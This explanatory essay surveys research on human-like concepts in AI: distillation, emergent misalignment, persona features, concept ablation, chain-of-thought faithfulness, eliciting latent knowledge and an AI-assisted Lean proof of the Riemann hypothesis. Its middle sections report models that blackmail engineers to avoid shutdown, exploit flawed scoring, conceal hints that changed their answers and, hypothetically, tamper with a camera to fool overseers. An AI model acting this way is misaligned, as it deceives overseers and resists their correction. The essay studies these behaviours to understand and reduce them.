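Nearly two-thirds of ViT-B's gain came from copying a better model. For the other two students, most or all of the gain came from the human choices. DINOv2 became less human-like when it copied the original teacher.

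The human choices contributed much less to learning from one example. The researchers attribute most of the improvement there to the teacher and the method of copying it. Fitting the teacher to people brought a further gain in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset. This gain was small but statistically significant. Human concepts therefore added something that equal training without them did not, as the reliability claim predicts, but crediting them with the whole improvement would overstate their effect several times over.

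The evidence on robustness is less direct. The original SigLIP improved on the test with new dog breeds after training on the judgements of its adjusted version, and some student models overtook it. The researchers take this as a sign that the human part of the data mattered, since a model would gain little from copying its own judgements. But the SigLIP models got slightly worse on blurred or noisy pictures, and on drawings and sculptures. A newer version, SigLIP 2, improved little or not at all on such tests and sometimes did worse, perhaps because it had less to learn from the teacher.

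The researchers then took the 200 pairs of pictures on which the two versions of ViT-B differed most, and asked 49 people how similar the two pictures in each pair were in content. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version whose teacher had learned from human choices and at −0.12 with the other. The second version seemed to rely more on colour and style, and separated a colour photograph of an object from a black-and-white one.

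Human choices also could not replace ordinary training. A network trained from scratch on only the teacher's judgements recognised ImageNet categories from one example about 27% of the time, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that people's judgements vary between cultures and contain contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

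### How one bad habit spreads

The concepts in these experiments, such as "animal" and "U shape", were harmless. Language models also learn concepts of human character from what people write, and these can spread bad behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

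One rival explanation is that any fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code, which did not cause the broad misbehaviour. They also kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The misbehaviour almost disappeared. The assistant's code was the same under the original and changed requests, so the flaws alone could not have been the cause. The two versions differed in whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

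As with the stars and moons, more than one rule fitted the examples. The model could have learned to write insecure code, which applies only to programming, or to behave in every situation like someone who secretly harms the people they are helping. The second rule is roughly what a person would conclude about a programmer who wrote such code. The model's harmful behaviour spread beyond programming because it generalised in a fairly human-like way.

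In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for this second rule inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's representations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. One of the most important was most active on passages in which morally dubious characters speak, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

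Increasing the "persona" feature in the original model led it to give misaligned answers, and reducing the feature in misaligned models made such answers less common. The second result is better evidence that the fine-tuning worked through this feature, because pushing any model towards the speech of villains might produce villainous answers, even if the fine-tuning had acted in some other way. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. The researchers chose the name "persona" based on their interpretation of the passages that activated the feature, but the feature might cover something broader, such as hostile language in general.

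Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a theory of why such features exist. The company says human-like behaviour seems to be the default for AI assistants, and that it would not know how to train one that was not human-like. If a model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, fine-tuning may partly select which kind it imitates. Training it on a few examples of bad conduct would then also bring out other traits of the kind of person who behaves that way. This fits the results on insecure code, but a general habit of giving harmful answers could also explain many of them.

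### Blocking a concept during training

If a model spreads bad behaviour by means of a concept, preventing it from using that concept should stop the spread. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tested this. They first looked inside the model for directions that stood for unwanted concepts. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, *v*, and the amount of the concept in a representation *h* is *h* · *v*, calculated in the same way as the teacher's similarity scores. If *v* has length 1, then

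*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

removes the concept and leaves everything else in place. For example, if *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the amount of the concept is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*v* gives (0.8, −0.6), and the amount of the concept in this new representation is 0.

The researchers applied this subtraction throughout fine-tuning. Strengthening the concept at that point in the network could then no longer change the model's answers, so it could not improve the model's performance in training, and the model had to learn the task another way.

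When they fine-tuned models on insecure code this way, the models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as after ordinary fine-tuning. The models did just as well on the training task, so the improvement did not come from learning less. The training data were also identical, so extra or better examples cannot explain it. But any disturbance to a network during training may change how it generalises, so experiments of this kind also need a comparison with blocking the same number of randomly chosen directions.

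The method also reduced the models' reliance on misleading cues. Casademunt and colleagues report that this worked even when the cue was present in every training example, a case in which more data of the same kind could not have helped. An earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), included a task in which gender was a misleading cue, and blocking the concept of gender removed the problem completely. In another task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn to answer only the intended one, and the method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

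These experiments partly support both sides of the debate. The models learned to write insecure code without the blocked concepts, as those who think narrow competence is enough would expect. But blocking those concepts greatly changed what the models did outside the task, which is what the human-likeness claim is about.

The method depends on researchers recognising the unwanted concept. "A character who means harm", for example, is easy to recognise in the passages that activate it. If a model spread bad behaviour through a pattern that made no sense to people, researchers would not know which direction to block.

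### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers can also try to control which rule a model learns by explaining why the examples are right. In 2026, Anthropic published two comparisons of this approach with training on examples of behaviour alone.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which a model could advance its goals by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on similar situations, using only responses in which the model had behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When it rewrote the same responses so that the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%.

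The rewritten responses were presumably longer and may also have been better in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons. Another Anthropic result makes the amount of text a less likely explanation. The company built a different set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This set produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), a 28th as many as in the other set. It was also much less like the tests, so the model can't have succeeded just by recognising familiar situations. But Anthropic also found that the quality and variety of examples made a surprisingly large difference, so these could explain some of the gain.

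Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on different sets of documents explaining why an AI model had certain tastes in cheese. The explanation was a preference for affordable things in one set and for American things in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

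The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economics and culture. Both were fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations, so only the documents could explain the difference. Copies that had read the documents but had not been fine-tuned on the conversations showed the same values less strongly. The documents had given the model a concept, and fine-tuning led it to apply that concept more widely.

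Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem by writing documents about how an AI should think about being replaced, including why fear of being shut down can distort its judgement. They trained models on these documents and on ordinary conversations, then tested each model as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 5% of the time, down from 68%, and Qwen3-32B did so 7% of the time, down from 54%. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

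The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so extra data might again explain the improvement. The researchers varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and models also trained on the documents did better at every size. With the largest sets, however, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents if the examples included written reasoning. Enough examples may therefore have the same effect as the documents, at least on this test, where both versions scored close to zero and could hardly improve further.

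To test whether reasons work better than more rules, the researchers expanded five rules in two ways. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other added detailed sub-rules. The two versions were equally long, and the amount of training was the same. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model twists a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with sub-rules. The human concepts behind the rules therefore helped, but detailed instructions achieved a good part of the same effect.

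Documents can also change a model's behaviour for the worse. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in the way its work is scored. The texts contained no demonstrations, but the models went on to exploit such flaws more or less often depending on what the texts said. This suggests a simpler explanation for part of the success of teaching reasons. A model may behave better because it has read that models like it behave well, whether or not it understands the reasons.

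Developers also want to predict what else will change when they teach a model a particular value. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) took 66 values that developers try to instil and tested ways to predict how training a model on one would affect its behaviour on the others. Predictions based on the model's internal activity while it applied a value were significantly better than those based on written descriptions of the values. Two values that sound alike to a person may therefore affect a model quite differently.

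## Checking whether a system's explanation is true and useful

A model can have a human concept, describe it correctly and still not use it. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that run side by side inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds only the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to pick 95 over 85 or 105.

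When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

The model's description is false but still has some use, because anyone who believed it would correctly expect the model to get other sums right. It might also help them predict some mistakes. For example, if the rough estimate came out too low, at 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer someone gets by forgetting to carry the 1.

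Whether an explanation is faithful to how a system works is a separate question from whether it is useful, in the sense of helping a person predict what the system will do next. A complete list of a network's weights is faithful, since it describes exactly how the network works, but nobody could use it to predict an answer.

### Catching a false explanation from the inside

The evidence about addition is strong because the researchers changed the calculation as well as observing it. They found the same last-digit component active when the model completed a journal reference, which required adding the volume number to a year to get the publication date. When they replaced this component with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's date changed from 1995 to 1998. The model's method of adding is unfamiliar but general enough to work outside arithmetic exercises.

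Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand what the tools show about a few dozen words. Finding a calculation is therefore better evidence than failing to find one. For example, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could see no sign of a calculation, but the tools may have missed it. The evidence is more convincing when the problem included a hint about the answer, because the researchers could see Claude working backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it.

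### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Most people who judge a system cannot look inside it, but they can influence its answer in a known way and check whether its explanation mentions the influence. In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor had chosen A. When the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that offered the answer through unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity.

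Anthropic then trained Claude to make more use of its written reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic points out that the models could answer these questions without writing out their reasoning. On harder tasks, they might have to write down what they relied on.

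More recent figures are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had almost nothing to do with its rate. The kind of hint mattered more:

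| What the hint claimed | How often models acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to mention the influence of a user's or expert's stated opinion, which is much more common in ordinary use than a stolen answer key.

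Users may also see only the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but they may have left out the hint because the prompt asked them only to select an answer.

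### The same model at 39% and 95%

Much of the difference between studies comes from what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B, adds that it will check, and then argues for B on other grounds. It has mentioned the hint, but a reader would not learn that the hint decided the answer.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint, gave the 69.7% reported above. For the professor's opinion, the search with the panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first on one and seventh on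 the other.

Published figures for DeepSeek's R1 differ widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), an early study, reported one of these figures and also found a rate of only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

| Study | How often R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, Claude as judge | 74.8% |
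| Young, phrase search and panel | 94.8% |

The studies also used different hints, and Young's were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably made them easier to mention. Young did not have people label a sample of cases by hand, so we can't tell which of his methods is most accurate. A buyer can't reliably compare rates across studies. In all the studies, though, these models often left out something that changed their answer.

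### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

An explanation can be true without being complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests count incomplete explanations as false. A network does many calculations at once, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave some out.

To test this idea, they sampled many chains of thought for each question from three small models. They argued that if the models left out the hint only for lack of space, more attempts should produce more mentions. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning it at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts.

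This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that sometimes mentions the hint is more likely to mention it at least once if it gets more attempts. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts would mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who reads a single explanation would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. With two less obvious kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped.

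Their other evidence is better. Even when a chain of thought did not mention the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the written steps, so those steps were not just added afterwards. The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* includes reasoning models and reaches the same conclusion, that failing to mention a hint does not by itself prove an explanation unfaithful. But steps can affect an answer without revealing why the model took them. If a hint points to C, a model may build a case for C and rely on it, and the reader still won't know that the hint prompted it.

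Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions without hints and still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in models trained to reason.

### Rewarding what people would believe

Developers could try to train models to explain themselves better by rewarding explanations that people judge correct. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this might fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera could look just as good as one that protects the diamond. But to predict the false picture, the system must in some way represent the tampering, so its developers would like to ask it whether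 the diamond is really there.

They add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the system's internal representation of the situation. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- **The direct translator** converts the system's representation into human terms. If the system represents what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
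- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The people who label the training cases know what happened in them, so both reporters answer correctly. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the developers most need the truth. As with the stars and moons, more examples of the same kind would not help. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, which would reproduce them and so fit the training data better. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not solve the problem either, because it covers when a translation must exist, not whether training will find it.

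Other researchers have suggested favouring the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, which the human simulator makes little use of. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible, so its answers would vary with the state without revealing anything about it.

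Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a training method would fail, and they don't claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce. They find it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the system already represents. Claude's account of how it adds looks more like a human simulator's, because it is what a person would have said. But Claude probably learned to give that account by imitating human writing, not by being rewarded for convincing explanations, so the example shows only that a system can describe the human method for something it does differently.

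### Do explanations help anyone predict the system?

Usefulness is easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can compare what people predict from an explanation with what the system does. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, showed people a model's answer and explanation, then asked them what these implied about its answer to a related question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

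On yes-or-no questions, people's predictions were right about 80% of the time. Explanations people found most plausible were no better for prediction than the others. This supports the worry about training on human approval, since making explanations more convincing would not necessarily make them more informative. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much the explanations helped.

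Later studies ask for a prediction before and after showing the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 0.3.

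One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets. In one dataset, the models judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the two patients in a pair differed in at most two details, such as age. Other AI models predicted the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

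Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. A more modest reading is that a model's explanation is one more sample of the views it tends to express. An explanation that cites cholesterol can help a reader predict the model's next diagnosis, even if cholesterol played no part in the one being explained.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

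Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that both people and AI judges predicted a model's answers better when they saw its explanations. The explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, probably because the stronger judge could already guess more of the answers without them. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it. The people saw explanations only from GPT-4, which is much older than the models Mayne and colleagues tested.

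### When the predictor ignores the explanation

Using AI models to make the predictions is inexpensive, but they may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label short passages, such as biographies of dentists and surgeons. They chose passages so that the classifier was right about half of them, so always giving the correct label would score about 50%. On several datasets, the predicting models scored above 70% when told only the names of the categories, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

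Adding explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanation sometimes made little difference. For the category "dentist", one method produced the words "dentistry" and "teeth", while another produced "scholarship" and "professor", yet both scored 0.712 on the set of biographies that included dentists.

Hiding the category names creates a different problem. The researchers replaced "surgeon" with a label like "Class 0" and added a dummy explanation that gave only the name of the predicted category. The dummy contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method only because it revealed what the label stood for.

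### Explaining across different concepts

A person who learns from an explanation has to apply it to cases it does not mention, using their own sense of which cases are alike. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) measured how much this matters in an experiment with 480 people. Machine teachers labelled some examples, and the students had to work out the labels of the rest. Students generally learned more when the teacher's representation of the similarities between the objects matched their own.

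A closer match between teacher and students could make up for many errors. A teacher that never made a mistake but had a similarity score of 0.3 with its students did about as well as one that was wrong 40% of the time but had a score of 0.8. A perfectly accurate expert can choose examples that are typical in its own terms but confuse the student.

The researchers varied the teachers' error rates by calculation after the experiment, so the comparison does not show how students would react to a teacher they had caught making mistakes. The pattern was also less clear when each category filled a column in the display, which people seemed not to expect. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence for the explanation claim, because people learned less when the concepts did not match, even if the teachers' answers were flawless.

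### Building the concepts in

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making the system decide by means of human concepts in the first place. In a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, a first network rates a list of concepts and a second one uses only those ratings to reach a decision:

decision = *g*(*h*(*x*))

Here *x* is the input, *h* produces the concept ratings and *g* turns them into a decision. A program for emergency patients might rate "fever", "fast pulse" and "low blood pressure", then use these ratings to decide whether to warn of a blood infection. A nurse who knows the pulse rating is wrong can correct it and see whether the decision changes. The ratings determine the decision, but they don't show how the first network, *h*, produced them.

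The design can reduce accuracy, because the program has to treat patients with the same ratings alike. Suppose that 100 patients all have a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and 80 of them have an infection. With only these facts, no program can be right about more than 80 of them, even if the original records contain signs that would identify the other 20. A longer list of concepts would help, but someone has to think of the new concepts and label examples of each.

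Some programs score above this limit, which should make a buyer suspicious. A rating is usually a number between 0 and 1, and training can lead the first network to encode extra information in the decimals. It might rate "fever" at 0.91 for patients who seem infected and 0.92 for those who don't. A nurse would read both numbers as "fever", but the second network can treat them differently. Researchers call this leakage, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy above what the true concepts allow. If the program was right about 88 of the 100 patients, the leakage would be 8 percentage points.

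*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the right answer. A model that rated the concepts with decimals was still highly accurate. When it could give only yes-or-no ratings, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

Leakage also undermines the main advantage of the design. When the nurse changes 0.91 to 1, she erases the hidden signal, so the decision may get worse even though her correction was right. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats poor results after such corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but good results do not rule it out.

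Yes-or-no ratings leave much less room for leakage, but in the experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that used them started with far lower accuracy and caught up only after people had corrected a large share of the concepts. The paper proposes keeping decimal ratings but penalising extra information in them during training. With this method, accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts that people corrected.

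Newer versions use large pretrained models to label the concepts, which saves experts a lot of work. Researchers have also built concept layers into language models. Concepts can leak extra information even when their labels are correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that was better at predicting "male" because its rating for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team. In language models, concept layers are also likely to reduce accuracy more in open conversation than on a narrow task, because nobody can list in advance every concept a conversation might need.

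### A checklist for explanations

1. Decide what the explanation is for. A patient who has to wait is owed the real reason, while an engineer who may have to take over mainly needs to predict what the system will do.
2. Change something that could influence the answer, such as the user's stated opinion, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Run the unchanged question several times too, since some answers change by chance.
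3. Judge the text that users will actually see. A hidden chain of thought does not help them.
4. Count separately how often the explanation mentions the influence and how often it admits that the answer depended on it. Have people label a sample by hand.
5. Include cases in which an expert knows the truth but an ordinary reader would be fooled, and see which of the two the explanation agrees with.
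6. Ask future users to predict the system's answers to related cases, some with the explanation and some without. Include plenty of cases that the system gets wrong. Detecting a rise from 80% to 86% takes about 600 independent predictions of each kind.
7. Compare the explanation with a dummy that only restates the answer, and with another model's explanation of the same answer.
8. Record how often the explanation made people confident and wrong. A good average can hide this.
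9. If the system has a concept bottleneck, correct its ratings and check that its decisions improve. Then see how well it does with only the concepts that should be irrelevant. If it still does well, the ratings are leaking.

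## Explaining results that people cannot yet follow

A hospital can only test its program's explanations against cases, but mathematicians can sometimes get a mechanical guarantee that an argument is correct. In November 2026 they got such a guarantee for an argument that nobody could follow.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. No paper explained the argument, and only one of more than 175,000 files contained any comments, as Jay reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026).

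The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These inputs are complex numbers, which we can draw as points on a plane. The hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the vertical line where the horizontal coordinate is 1/2. If so, the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly √*x*, or about 100 million when *x* is 10¹⁶. In October an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a horizontal coordinate above 7/8, which limits the difference to roughly *x*^(7/8), or 100 trillion for the same *x*.

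### What the certificate guarantees

Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from proof checking.

Code can still pass this check without proving what people think it proves. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, answers all four:

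- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that exact statement?** If a file redefined "prime" so that no number counted as one, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found no such trick.
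- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one, as long as standard set theory is sound.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. The check found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

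This leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true. The first question still required human concepts. A checker doesn't need the concept of a prime number, but people had to decide that the formal statement captured the problem they cared about.

The certificate doesn't show which steps are new, why the argument works or what else the method could prove. The code is a perfectly faithful account, but hardly anyone can use it, and the same is true of a complete list of a network's weights.

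A certificate also covers only the code, not any written explanation that comes with it. Torres (2026) gives an example in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the written proof. Someone reading the written proof could easily have taken the certificate as evidence for an argument that Lean had never checked.

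On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate of repairs that Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, objected to how OpenAI presented the results. She argued that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known.

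Some AI proofs are readable. The result about the 7/8 line came from the same release as a 199-page paper, and less than two weeks later Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had made sense of the result.

### Making the proof readable

The first attempt to shorten the Riemann proof failed. Volunteers used software to delete everything that the final theorems did not depend on, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

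Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. By the next day, Rubinstein had run it through six checkers, and all of them accepted it as a proof of the same theorems. A second edition, with 300,000 lines and many explanatory notes, is meant for people to read.

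Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original would fill 250,000, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. But Alpöge has since called that number a joke, and the real figure is about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of compact code may contain much more mathematics than a line of the original.

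Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, and proves the estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. These gaps in the guide cast no doubt on the Lean proof, but a reader who wants to know why the main inequality holds still has to read the code.

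Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps the argument in 14 parts. On this map, the proof first sets a limit on a weighted sum over the primes. Throughout long stretches of *x*, starting as far out as we like, the sum never rises above *x* to a power slightly greater than 1/2, such as 0.51. A zero with a coordinate of 0.6 would make the sum rise and fall in waves that grow like *x*^0.6. When *x* is 10¹⁰⁰, *x*^0.6 is a billion times larger than *x*^0.51, so far enough out some wave would break the limit. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line, and because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, there are none to the left either.

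Number theorists know this kind of reasoning well. The hard part is proving the limit, and most of what still needs explaining is in that step. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Length or unfamiliar concepts?

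People might be unable to follow the proof because it uses concepts they don't have, or because it is too long. Early readings suggest that length is the main obstacle. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, but he too recognised large areas of existing mathematics in it. Volunteers who analysed the original code found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked.

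A huge Lean proof can also be based on an argument that people worked out. In August, Anthropic used many AI agents to translate into Lean the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. By Anthropic's count, the result had 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

The Riemann proof may draw on an unusually wide range of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five Lean proofs by sorting their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). Zador, who is not a mathematician, had software sort the steps by the names of files and results, so these figures are rough. They fit his view that Claude succeeded by searching the literature of every field at once. He adds that, as far as mathematicians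 can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

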